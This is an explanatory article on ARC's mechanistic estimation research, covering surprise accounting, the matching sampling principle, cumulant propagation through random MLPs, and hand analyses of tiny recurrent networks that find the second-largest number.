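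Another ARC researcher first suggested postponing the problem until there was a formal theory of heuristic explanations. He later agreed that no realistic application could avoid the problem, since any model worth worrying about learns from real data, and said ARC should work on both the problem and the theory to some extent.

More recently, ARC has distinguished between the model, which an explanation must take apart, and the world's data, which can be measured from samples. For example, no analysis of a chatbot's weights can establish how often people ask it for homework help, so sampling is acceptable there. The model needs closer scrutiny because training has shaped its weights to look good to us, and possibly to fool us, while nobody has shaped the world's data in that way, apart from deliberate tampering. This is a sensible rule for inputs, though ARC says it has spent very little time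 on the problem. The rule doesn't determine which of the facts stored in the weights may go unexplained.

The problem also arises when a model uses outside tools. If it solves problems by running Python code, its success rate depends on the Python interpreter as well as on its weights. ARC held that the explanation should contain as much information about the tool as the model does. The former researcher never understood how that could explain the actual success rate, which depends on how the tool really works. Small networks trained on mathematical tasks avoid this problem because their inputs and the right answers are exactly defined, so a complete explanation is at least possible in principle.

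### Whether a person must be able to follow it

The Alignment Research Center doesn't require readable explanations, mainly because it thinks it is unsafe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the opposite assumption, that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise. They call this conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. They also deny that compression is enough for understanding, since zipping a file makes it shorter but no clearer.

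In their view, the best explanation depends on which concepts a person already has, and on whether they want a rough way to steer the model or a guarantee about its performance. Hilton's explanation of the Boolean circuit takes one sentence for a reader who knows De Morgan's laws, while anyone else would have to learn the laws first. The total surprise is 23 bits for both readers. Because total surprise ignores what a reader already knows, it misses something that matters to readers, but it also allows people with different backgrounds to compare explanations on one scale.

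*Evaluating Explanations* lists qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true, and some of them resemble ARC's score. An explanation E is "hard to vary" if no small change to it would increase

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability E gives to the observations and k(E) is its complexity. If we measure both terms in bits, this is a two-part sum like total surprise with the sign reversed. But it only has to beat nearby alternatives. The 107-bit explanation of the Boolean circuit, where a search that adds one fact at a time gets stuck, would therefore count as hard to vary if we used surprise as the measure of complexity. Comparing 107 bits with the 23 bits that went into building the circuit shows that most of the explanation is missing.

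The list also includes qualities that total surprise doesn't measure directly. One is fruitfulness, the probability an explanation gives to observations made after it was proposed. This would help expose an explanation that someone had adjusted until it reproduced the model's known accuracy. Another is unification, which favours explanations that connect many observations. An account of induction heads is valuable partly because language models use them in many different tasks.

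A program could apply all of these tests without a human reader, even to an explanation as large as the network. People need to understand an explanation when they have to do something with it that no program can, such as notice that it answers the wrong question. They could then reasonably prefer a readable explanation that totals 200 bits to an unreadable one that totals 150.

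## Comparing an explanation's estimate with random sampling

Surprise accounting needs a probability for every feature that an explanation mentions, and nobody has a settled way to choose those probabilities for a large trained network. In 2025, ARC adopted a more practical test. An estimator receives a network's weights and an explanation of them, and estimates the network's average output using a limited amount of computation. Researchers then compare its error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation.

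Random sampling is a hard baseline to beat. The expected squared error after N random runs is Var/N, where Var is the variance of the network's output across inputs. For a model that answers correctly half the time, the variance is 0.25, so 10,000 runs give an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point. This formula holds however complicated the network is. But making the estimate ten times as accurate takes a hundred times as many runs.

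### What makes an estimate mechanistic

The easiest way to match sampling is to sample, so ARC adds the requirement that the estimate be mechanistic, meaning that the estimator deduces it from the network's structure. Its central example is a model that reads strings of n binary digits. Suppose the explanation gives no reason for the average output to differ from 0. The estimator runs the model on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. ARC holds that a mechanistic estimator should now answer

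100/2ⁿ,

while sampling would answer 1. The same reasoning moved the estimate for the 20-input Boolean circuit only from 50% to 50.005% after 100 TRUEs. If the model does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation for it, and the estimator's error shows that it hasn't received that explanation.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rule of thumb in 2025 was that the estimator should avoid random sampling, though it said this was not entirely correct. The 2026 overview of ARC's research gives a better working rule, which is that the estimator should never rely on the assumption that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. This rule also covers a network's parts. If two neurons tend to be active together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't extrapolate that pattern to inputs in general. It also can't apply sampling to a complicated object built from the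 weights.

Under the newer rule, a mechanistic estimator can still use random numbers. The overview's example is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we pick 1,000 of these numbers at random and their scores add up to 30. Sampling estimates the average as 30 divided by 1,000, or 0.03. A mechanistic estimator could presume that the two scores are equally common and that different numbers' scores are unrelated. It would then divide the same 30 by 2³⁰, which gives about 0.00000003.

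The mechanistic estimate of zero is probably much more accurate here than random sampling. If the scores behave like coin tosses, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from zero, while an estimate from a sample of 1,000 is typically off by about 0.03. Mathematicians have proved that the two possible scores are equally common in the long run, but not that the scores are independent of one another. If they turned out to be related, ARC would expect someone to be able to point out how, and the estimator could then use that in its explanation.

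### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimator with the right explanation can always do at least as well as sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Let M be an architecture, which is a network's layout without its weights. Let θ be the weights, M_θ(x) the output on an input x, π the explanation, G_M the estimator and ε a tolerance for error. ARC's first version of the principle is:

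- for every architecture M, there is an estimator G_M such that,
- for all weights θ, there is an explanation π with |π| ≤ O(|θ|) such that,
- for every tolerance ε > 0, the estimator meets three conditions:
  1. it runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
  2. (G_M(θ, π, ε) − E_x[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε² · Var_x[M_θ(x)];
  3. it is mechanistic.

The notation O(…) means "at most some fixed multiple of". The tolerance ε sets the time budget, so ε = 0.01 allows time for about 10,000 runs of the model. The right-hand side of the second condition is the expected squared error of sampling with that many runs.

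A single estimator has to work for every network with the same architecture, including networks whose weights an adversary chose, so nobody can design it around a convenient case. The explanation is chosen after the weights, so it can be specific to them, but it can't be much longer than they are. It is chosen before the tolerance, so the same explanation has to support both a quick, rough estimate and a slow, precise one.

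This version has a loophole. If a network's average output is 0.37, the explanation could be the number 0.37, which the estimator would repeat. That explanation is short, takes no time to use and gives a perfect estimate, but it contains nothing about how the network works.

ARC's repair is to ask a question that the explanation can't anticipate. It divides the model's input into a context c and a remainder x, and replaces the second condition with

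E_c[(G_M(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

The explanation is now fixed before anyone draws the context c at random. In the largest-number task, c could be the first two numbers and x the other two. The estimator would then have to predict the transformer's accuracy for whichever first two numbers were drawn. The condition only has to hold on average over c, because a context could be the code of an arbitrary program that the model then runs, and an explanation written in advance can't explain every program.

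A context of 100 binary digits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so no explanation of a realistic length could list all the answers. The repair is less effective for short contexts. Two numbers between 0 and 63 have only 4,096 combinations, and an explanation of a large network would have room for a table of all 4,096 answers. Only the third condition, which ARC can't define, rules out such a table. It also rules out ordinary sampling, which meets the other two conditions on average.

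Even so, the conjecture is bold. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, it would mean that we could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of the networks' strategies.

One reader objected that simple random sampling is a weak baseline because statisticians have better methods, such as importance sampling, which concentrates the runs on the inputs that matter most and corrects for the uneven sampling. ARC replied that we can treat the improved sampler as the model. Its input is a string of random choices and its output is an estimate, so its average output is the quantity we want. If the principle holds for this new model with ε = 1, some mechanistic estimator is at least as accurate as one run of the improved sampler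 and takes about as long. ARC conceded that the argument isn't quite airtight.

### A Boolean circuit with ten inputs that matter

To show why the principle is plausible, ARC imagines a Boolean circuit with 100 inputs. A simple heuristic argument suggests that the output is 1 in half of cases, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. To match sampling, a mechanistic estimator needs to account for the source of that one-point difference.

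One possibility is that gates share inputs. Shared inputs are also why the simple estimate for the three-input circuit was 47% instead of 25%. If an explanation includes these overlaps, we can use it to correct the estimate without any runs.

The other possibility is that only the first ten inputs affect the output. They have 1,024 combinations, and the circuit outputs 1 for 502 of them, or 49%. Chance can easily produce a deviation this small from 512, so there is no underlying reason to look for. The explanation should include only the fact that the other 90 inputs don't matter. The estimator can then run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer. Random sampling with 1,024 runs would typically be off by about 1.6 percentage points, more than the roughly 1-point difference from 50% it was supposed to detect.

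With a budget of 512 runs, the estimator should check 512 different combinations and count the rest as half ones and half zeros. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling. Its squared error is a quarter of sampling's, and the advantage is smallest at this budget. ARC therefore expects only to match sampling or do slightly better in the least favourable cases. It hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure for an explanation to describe.

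### Finding the explanation during training

The principle says that a good explanation exists, which is of little use if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain". Let Train be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights, and let Explain be an algorithm that turns the same seed into an explanation. For every Train there must be an Explain with

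Time(Explain) ≤ O(Time(Train)),

and the estimator must then satisfy

E_{c,s}[(G_M(Train(s), Explain(s), c, ε) − E_x[M_{Train(s)}(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_{c,s}[Var_x[M_{Train(s)}(c, x)]].

The time limit and the mechanistic requirement stay the same. The average now covers training runs as well as contexts, so the estimator can fail on an occasional unlucky run. Because the seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, Explain can follow every step of training, which could let it record structure that obfuscated weights would hide. If Explain takes as long as training, it doubles the total time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

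Neither version requires the estimator to check that the explanation is true. Suppose the training algorithm tries many random settings of the weights and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. Explain can detect this but can't give a short proof of it, so the estimator has to rely on the explanation without checking it. ARC accepts this because the principle already guarantees accurate estimates. It considered a version with checkable explanations, but the estimator would take |θ| times as long, where |θ| is the size of the weights. For a network with a billion parameters, that would be about a billion times as long.

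This standard for a correct explanation is much looser than the standard for a formal proof, because a false statement in π matters only if it makes the estimates worse.

### Carrying a distribution through an untrained network

The clearest success so far is on multilayer perceptrons with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes a method that uses the weights of one network to estimate its average output over Gaussian inputs, without running the network on any of them. Much of the existing theory of wide random networks instead concerns the average over random weights for a fixed input.

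The method, cumulant propagation, describes the activations in each layer with statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and a covariance measures how much two activations rise and fall together. Third- and higher-order cumulants measure how the distribution of the activations departs from a bell curve, and they are all zero if it doesn't.

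We can carry these statistics forward through the small network that compares x and y, where h₁ = ReLU(x − y), h₂ = ReLU(y − x) and the output is h₁ − h₂. Suppose x and y are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Then x − y and y − x each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2. Applying ReLU to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ gives an average of about 0.399σ, so h₁ and h₂ both average about 0.399 × √2 ≈ 0.564. The output therefore averages 0.564 − 0.564 = 0.

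Now suppose another layer applies ReLU to this output. To find the new average, we need the variance of h₁ − h₂. Each activation has a variance of 0.682. If we assume they are independent, their difference has a variance of 1.363 and the new average is 0.466. But h₁ is zero whenever h₂ is positive, and their covariance is −0.318. Including it raises the variance to 2 and the new average to 0.564, which is the exact answer.

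In larger networks, the method tracks cumulants up to some order K by alternating between two steps. It first calculates directly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes the cumulants. It then approximates ReLU with a polynomial suited to the current mean and variance, dropping the terms that matter least. In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total roughly follows a bell curve, and the squared error from ignoring higher-order cumulants shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the number of neurons per layer.

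That result depends on calculating cumulants with extra precision when they involve the same neuron more than once. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance, which is its covariance with itself, does not. The same is true at higher orders. When the researchers removed the extra precision, the error stopped shrinking with width.

### What the theorem and the experiments show

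Sampling takes time O(n²/ε²) to reach a mean squared error of ε², because each run multiplies by matrices with n² entries and it takes about 1/ε² runs. The fastest version of cumulant propagation takes O(n/ε²), which is less by a factor of n. It achieves this by storing the higher-order cumulants in a compressed form. The researchers proved the result under these conditions:

- the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows;
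- the weights are independent draws from a bell curve, and the error is an average over those draws;
- each neuron applies a polynomial instead of ReLU;
- ε² shrinks at least as fast as 1/n², though no faster than some fixed power of 1/n.

Without the requirement that ε² shrink at least as fast as 1/n², they proved only that the method matches sampling. The theorem requires polynomial activations, so it doesn't cover the ReLU networks in their main experiments, although they believe they could extend it.

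Those experiments used networks with 256 neurons per layer. To find the true averages, the researchers ran about 17 billion samples through each network. With four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling over compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same mean squared error. With two hidden layers the advantage was around a thousandfold, but with eight the method did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its samples more evenly, improved on simple sampling by a factor of at most about 10.

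Cumulant propagation's advantage over sampling was larger for rare events. In one test, the network's last step output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and cumulant propagation used about as much arithmetic as running the network on 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability of outputting 1 is below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation's relative error was still under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller.

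All of these comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the researchers left out duplicate operations that a better implementation would avoid. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes in a footnote that the algorithms often do worse than sampling when compared by running time, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware. That is a reasonable excuse for a first demonstration, but the hundredfold gain doesn't yet translate into faster answers.

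### Why no explanation was necessary

These networks had random weights and no training, so nobody had to supply an explanation. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, such a network has no structure that someone needs to point out. In the notation of the principle, θ is empty and the random weights are the context c. The experiments therefore tested how good the default estimate is, in the sense of the presumption of independence. They did not test whether anyone can improve that estimate by finding structure in a network.

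*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers several other random problems of this kind, including estimating the number of ways to satisfy a random logical formula and estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s. ARC's methods roughly match sampling on most of these problems but are further behind on the permanent.

ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. Untrained networks are the base case, and the inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training. Cumulant propagation starts from a bell curve and tracks the lowest-order departures from it, but in a trained network a few specific higher-order departures can matter much more. Nobody has an algorithm that identifies which higher-order departures the estimator should track as the weights change.

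*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* describes an experiment that used cumulant propagation to train a small network to imitate a larger random one, adjusting the small network's weights to reduce the estimated loss. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The paper suggests that the estimates may have become less reliable once the small network was no longer random.

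In 2025, ARC also reported partial progress on a trained network with one very wide hidden layer. ARC didn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, since training might make the high-order cumulants the largest. Instead, the explanation would consist of tables of coefficients for a polynomial that approximates the network. ARC believes an algorithm could learn these tables alongside training. Turning them into an estimate requires summing an infinite series, which ARC could do by brute force only if the hidden layer was enormously wider than the input.

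ARC also now doubts that its proposal to treat trained weights as a typical draw from some structured distribution works as originally stated. A network might first scramble its own weights with a function nobody can reverse, then use only the scrambled result. The estimator would need a short description of that result, which a description of the weights might not provide.

### Where the test and surprise accounting disagree

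Surprise accounting and the comparison with sampling both favour an explanation that accounts for a behaviour over one that leaves it to chance, but they can rank explanations differently. For example, Hilton's Boolean circuit always outputs TRUE, so its output has no variance and a single sample run gives the right average. Under the first version of the principle, the mechanistic estimate must then be exactly right for every ε, including those that allow only a run or two. The 23-bit explanation meets this requirement. Knowing only that the final gate is an OR gives an estimate of 75%, which fails, as does the 50% estimate made with no explanation. Under surprise accounting, however, knowing about the OR gate is a large improvement over having no explanation, because it lowers the total from 256 bits to about 107.

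With a larger budget, the disagreement is reversed. An estimator that has time for 256 runs can check every combination of inputs and report that the output is always TRUE. It passes the test without an explanation, but its total surprise is still 256 bits. Comparing error with sampling therefore helps evaluate an explanation only if the budget is too small to check every combination.

Mentioning an irrelevant pattern, such as seven AND gates in the top half of the circuit, raises an explanation's total surprise, but the sampling test doesn't penalise it as long as the explanation stays within its length limit. An explanation as long as the network's weights could contain thousands of such facts. The random context makes it harder to use coincidences to fix one particular estimate, but it doesn't penalise facts that have no effect.

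The sampling test needs no reference class, and researchers can apply it today to any estimator that returns a number. According to a summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle might provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability tied to practical value. But methods that explain very little can pass a test of practical value.

### A good score without an explanation

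A reader of *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* raised the concern that an automated search for better algorithms could find a formula that scores well without anyone knowing why it works or when it would stop working. For example, adding up some of the numbers in a network's last layer might predict its average output better than sampling does. ARC replied that having a concrete measure of progress is part of the appeal of this research. It suspects that people could extract useful ideas from any algorithm with a very low error for its compute budget, though it said this remains to be seen.

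ARC is testing this in a public contest on random networks, where entrants can use any method, including sampling and code written by language models. ARC says that its own methods break down as networks get deeper, but it strongly expects the best possible methods to be mechanistic. The contest's networks first had 8 hidden layers, then 32, and now have 16 much wider ones. Entries close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

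In the warm-up round, the leading entries apparently used trained networks to correct the estimates from cumulant propagation. This correction assumes that new networks will resemble the ones used to fit it, so it goes against ARC's rule about unseen behaviour even if it never samples an input. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC offers separate prizes for the method that most improves understanding, and is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, finely tuned constants or opaque code. People will award those prizes at their discretion, which suggests that ARC doesn't think the score alone can identify a good explanation.

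Another reader wanted a contest on trained networks, where there would be something to explain. ARC answered that such a contest would be easier to win without explaining anything. Once the organisers announced how they would train the networks, entrants could train thousands of their own and fit a program that predicts the answer from the weights. ARC also argued that researchers need to be able to handle the disorder of random networks first, because trained networks still contain all of it. This is a judgement about the order of research, and success on random networks doesn't show that researchers can then handle trained ones. ARC says that good methods for trained networks are hard to design even when the networks are tiny.

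## Explanations of trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

ARC's trained-network test cases are the tiny models in AlgZoo, which it released in January 2026. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters, and each does a small task with an exact right answer. The code library *candle-mi 0.1.8*, which supports these models, lists four tasks. Recurrent networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, find the position of the median, or output the median itself. Transformers find the longest cycle in a permutation, which is the largest group of items that a rearrangement moves in a loop.

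ARC has spent by far the most time on the second-largest number. In the sequence 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 0.3, the right answer is "second place", because 0.9 is the second largest. The inputs are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The network reads them one at a time and updates a list h of hidden activations:

h₀ = 0

h_(t+1) = ReLU(W_hh·h_t + W_hi·x_t), for t = 0, …, n − 1

scores = W_oh·h_n

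Here x_t is the number being read, W_hi holds the weights on that number, and W_hh holds the weights through which the old activations affect the new ones. After the last number, W_oh turns the activations into one score for each position, and the position with the highest score is the answer. With d hidden neurons and n numbers, the network has d(1 + d + n) parameters.

| Parameters | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Accuracy | Accuracy of a hand-built network |
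|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | about 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 hidden neurons) |

ARC believes it understands the 10-parameter network fully and the 32-parameter network more or less fully. It has put substantial effort into understanding the 432-parameter network but has not succeeded.

### Ten parameters and six regions

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. ARC starts by rescaling the two hidden neurons so that each input weight has size 1. This doesn't affect the output. ReLU(z/2) is always half of ReLU(z), so we can halve a neuron's activation and double its outgoing weights to compensate.

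After rescaling, one neuron has an input weight of +1 and the other −1. Call their activations u and v. Once the network has read the first number, u = ReLU(x₀) and v = ReLU(−x₀), so u is active if x₀ is positive and v is active if it is negative. After the second number, they become

u′ = ReLU(x₁ − a·u + b·v) and v′ = ReLU(−x₁ + c·u − d·v).

In the trained network, a and d lie between 0 and 1, while b and c are at least 1. Let Δ be the score for the second position minus the score for the first. It works out as

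Δ = Q·v′ − P·u′,

where P and Q are positive numbers that come from the output weights. The network is right if Δ is positive whenever x₀ > x₁ and negative whenever x₁ > x₀.

Each ReLU is either on or off, which divides the possible pairs (x₀, x₁) into six regions. Within each region, Δ is a simple weighted difference of the two numbers:

| x₀ | x₁ | Active at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Above c·x₀ | u′ | P(a·x₀ − x₁) |
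| Positive | Between a·x₀ and c·x₀ | Both | (aP + cQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| Positive | Below a·x₀ | v′ | Q(c·x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Above d·x₀ | u′ | P(b·x₀ − x₁) |
| Negative | Between b·x₀ and d·x₀ | Both | (bP + dQ)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| Negative | Below b·x₀ | v′ | Q(d·x₀ − x₁) |

In the four regions with one active neuron, the answer is always right. For example, in the top row x₁ is larger than c·x₀, which is at least x₀. Since a is at most 1, a·x₀ − x₁ is negative, as it should be.

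The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two regions, so mistakes are possible there. The network avoids them only if Δ changes sign exactly on that line, which requires the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ to be equal. For positive x₀ this means

(1 − a)P = (c − 1)Q,

and for negative x₀ it means (b − 1)P = (1 − d)Q. Training came close to both. ARC finds that the two coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, in each region.

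The error rate follows from this by geometry. If the coefficients differ by 1 part in 2,048, the line on which Δ changes sign is tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by 1/4,096 of a radian. The network errs on pairs that fall between these two lines, in a thin wedge on each side of the origin. Together the two wedges span 1/2,048 of a radian out of the full 2π. The bell-curve inputs are equally likely to fall in any direction from the origin, so the network errs on about one pair in 2π × 2,048, or roughly 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

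The estimate takes only a few operations. Sampling would take about 13,000 runs to produce one error on average, and tens of thousands to estimate the error rate with any confidence. ARC could have made its estimate almost exact by computing the coefficients in the two middle regions instead of only noting how close they are.

The formulas also show how to build a perfect network. If a, b, c and d all equal 1, the two middle regions disappear and the final activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). These are the hidden neurons of the comparing network used as an example at the start.

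### How firm is the 40-bit tally?

ARC scores its explanation by counting the facts it had to check in the weights. The signs of all ten parameters, and whether each of the four entries of W_hh is larger or smaller than 1 in magnitude, take 14 bits. Checking which coefficient is larger in each of the four one-neuron regions adds 4 bits. The near-equalities in the two middle regions add 11 bits each, 22 in total. Rescaling the neurons and deriving the formula for Δ add nothing, because they would work for any parameters. The explanation leaves almost no surprise in the accuracy, so the total is about 40 bits.

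ARC says this "plausibly matches" the bits of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make the coefficients in the middle regions almost equal. ARC is therefore relatively comfortable calling it a full understanding. The argument about coefficients supports the largest item, the 22 bits, but ARC gives no separate measurement of how much optimisation training supplied.

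The other items look slightly too high. In the one-neuron regions, which coefficient is larger depends only on whether a, b, c and d exceed 1. In the top row, for instance, the coefficients are aP and P. ARC had already counted those four facts, and a check whose result is already implied should add no bits, so the total falls to 36 bits. The explanation also uses only the signs of P and Q, not of all four output weights, which removes 2 more. Exchanging the two hidden neurons leaves the network unchanged, so it is enough to know that their input weights have opposite signs, which removes 1 more and leaves about 33 bits.

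If these counts are right, training can't have supplied more than about 33 bits of optimisation for this accuracy, because no explanation can total fewer bits than the selection when the probabilities are exact. The 40-bit version would then narrowly miss ARC's standard. The 33-bit version might meet it, unless random weights can reach the same accuracy in other, more common ways. This network is small enough to check by drawing random weights. At 33 bits, about one draw in 8.6 billion should be as accurate, and the table gives each draw's error rate without running it on any inputs. The result would still depend on the distribution of the random weights, and the tally assumes that every sign was equally likely to be positive or negative.

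None of this changes the mechanism, and an error of a few bits hardly matters when the account predicts the error rate so well. But it means that whether we have a "full understanding" of this network is a matter of judgement, even though it has only ten parameters.

### Why checking every region stops working

ARC describes this analysis as fairly "brute force" because it checks the regions one by one. ARC would not accept the same approach as a full understanding of a much deeper network. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and each region adds some surprise. The total soon exceeds the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is the most that training could have supplied.

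The small network shows how quickly this could happen. It has two regions after the first number (x₀ positive or negative) and six after the second. If each later step also tripled the count, a sequence of ten numbers would produce 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 regions. The largest network's 432 parameters take up 13,824 bits at 32 bits each, so even 1 bit per region would take far more space than the parameters. That network also has 16 neurons switching on and off instead of two, so its real count could be much higher. Visiting all the regions would also make the estimate slower than sampling.

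### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetries

The network for three numbers is already deep enough that ARC wouldn't accept a region-by-region check alone. Its researchers reduced the work with approximate symmetries, which are changes to the input or the neurons that barely affect the network's behavior. ARC links to two sets of notes on this, *Symmetric RNNs* by George Robinson and *Heuristic explanations for 2nd argmax models* by Jacob Hilton.

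Symmetry can reduce the number of checks needed. In the 10-parameter network, changing the sign of both numbers swaps the roles of u and v. If a equalled d, b equalled c and P equalled Q, the bottom half of the table would repeat the top half, and three checks would cover all six regions. The three-number task has a related symmetry, because the second largest of three numbers is the middle one and stays in the same place when all the signs change. If a trained network roughly had this symmetry, someone could analyse only the sequences that start with a positive number and carry the results over to the rest.

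When a symmetry holds only approximately, stating that certain weights nearly match adds bits to the explanation, and treating them as exactly equal adds error to the estimate. Hilton's notes give two estimates of the network's accuracy, which use different symmetries and so take different amounts of computation. Together they roughly match the efficiency of sampling. For a network that is right 98.5% of the time, sampling is typically off by about 1.2 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.12 after 10,000.

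One accurate estimate wouldn't establish this, because it could be close by luck. ARC adds random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy noticeably, and averages the squared error over many noisy copies. This is a substitute for retraining the network from different random seeds, and it takes less compute. It is also a more lenient test, because every copy starts from the same solution, while a new training run might reach a different one.

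ARC is less sure about surprise accounting here, saying only that it thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding and that this is less clear than for the 10-parameter network. The analysis did let its researchers build a better network by hand, which gets one sequence in 10,000 wrong (99.99% accuracy) instead of about one in 67. This is good evidence that they understand how a network of this kind can solve the task, but weaker evidence that they have accounted for the trained network's errors.

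### Running maxima in the 432-parameter network

For ten numbers and 16 neurons, ARC gave up on listing regions and looked for neurons whose activations have a simple meaning. After rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 turn out to depend on almost nothing except each other and the latest number. Writing n₂ and n₄ for their activations, the approximate weights give

new n₂ = n₂ + n₄ and new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄),

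where x is the number being read.

Together these two neurons keep track of m, the largest number so far, which starts at 0. Suppose that n₂ + n₄ = m at some step. After the next number, x, the new n₂ is m, and the new n₄ is ReLU(x − m), the amount by which x exceeds m, or zero if it doesn't. Their sum is the new maximum. Both activations start at zero, so the sum equals the maximum at every step. Neuron 2 therefore holds the maximum before the latest number, and neuron 4 holds the increase from that number.

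On the sequence 0.5, 0.9, 1.2, 0.3, the pair (n₂, n₄) goes through (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.4), (0.9, 0.3) and (1.2, 0).

Neurons 6 and 7 read from this pair:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x) and new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x).

Since ReLU(p − x) equals max(p, x) − x, neuron 7 computes the maximum of all the numbers so far, minus the latest one. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, because n₂ doesn't yet depend on that number. At the end of the example, n₇ is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Leaving out the third number lowers the maximum to 0.9, so n₆ is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

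Neuron 1 combines all four:

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x).

If y is the number that came before x, then n₂ + n₄ is the full maximum up to y, n₇ is that maximum minus y, and n₆ is the maximum without the number before y, again minus y. Most of the terms cancel, leaving the maximum without the number before y. Neuron 1 therefore computes a maximum that leaves out the number two places before the latest.

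ARC calls these quantities leave-one-out maxima. They are useful for this task because leaving out the largest number reduces the maximum to the second-largest value, while leaving out any other number doesn't change it. The ten maxima together therefore determine which number is the largest and what the second-largest value is. At the end of the sequence, neurons 2, 6 and 1 supply the maxima that leave out the tenth, ninth and eighth numbers, respectively.

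ARC extended the pattern by hand to a network that uses 22 hidden neurons to form all ten and reaches 99% accuracy. Some of its errors may come from starting the running maximum at 0, which hides the second-largest number when it is negative. That happens when fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, which is 11 cases out of 1,024, or about 1.1%.

### Why the hand-built network is not an explanation

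The hand-built network shows that leave-one-out maxima are enough for the task. The trained network can't be a copy of that design, because it has only 16 hidden neurons and the design uses 22. ARC has matched five of the 16 to simple formulas. The incoming weights of those five make up 85 of the 432 parameters, about a fifth. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that don't simplify in the same way.

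The formulas are also only approximate, and ARC has not worked out how much the approximations matter. Small discrepancies can build up over ten steps. For example, if neuron 2 carried its value forward with a weight of 0.97 instead of 1, a maximum stored early in the sequence would lose about a fifth of its size over eight steps. ARC says the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

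The design of a network that is right 99% of the time doesn't explain why the trained network is right only 95.3% of the time. ARC considers the explanation incomplete because nobody has turned it into an adequate estimate of the trained network's accuracy. It expects that such an estimate would have to combine this search for meaningful neurons with the symmetry-based checks that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of it.

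ARC has publicly challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates the 432-parameter network's accuracy as well as sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million, which is trivial for a modern computer, and they typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. The test would again average over noisy copies of the weights. ARC has also supplied five more networks of the same design, on which a good method should also work.

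### What readers found

Two readers posted partial explanations of the 432-parameter network in the comments on ARC's announcement. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8. He found that what each receives from the other neurons is close to

α·M + β·max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second largest, and the coefficients α and β depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation in the activations, though nearer 95% in some subsets.

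ARC's derivation predicts this pattern for three of the four neurons. Neuron 6, for example, receives the maximum of the numbers before the most recent one, which is S if the most recent number was the largest and M otherwise, so the coefficients switch according to when the largest number arrived. But the reader obtained his coefficients by fitting them to observed activations. He said that he only partly understood how the weights produce them, had not looked at most of the other neurons, and didn't know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

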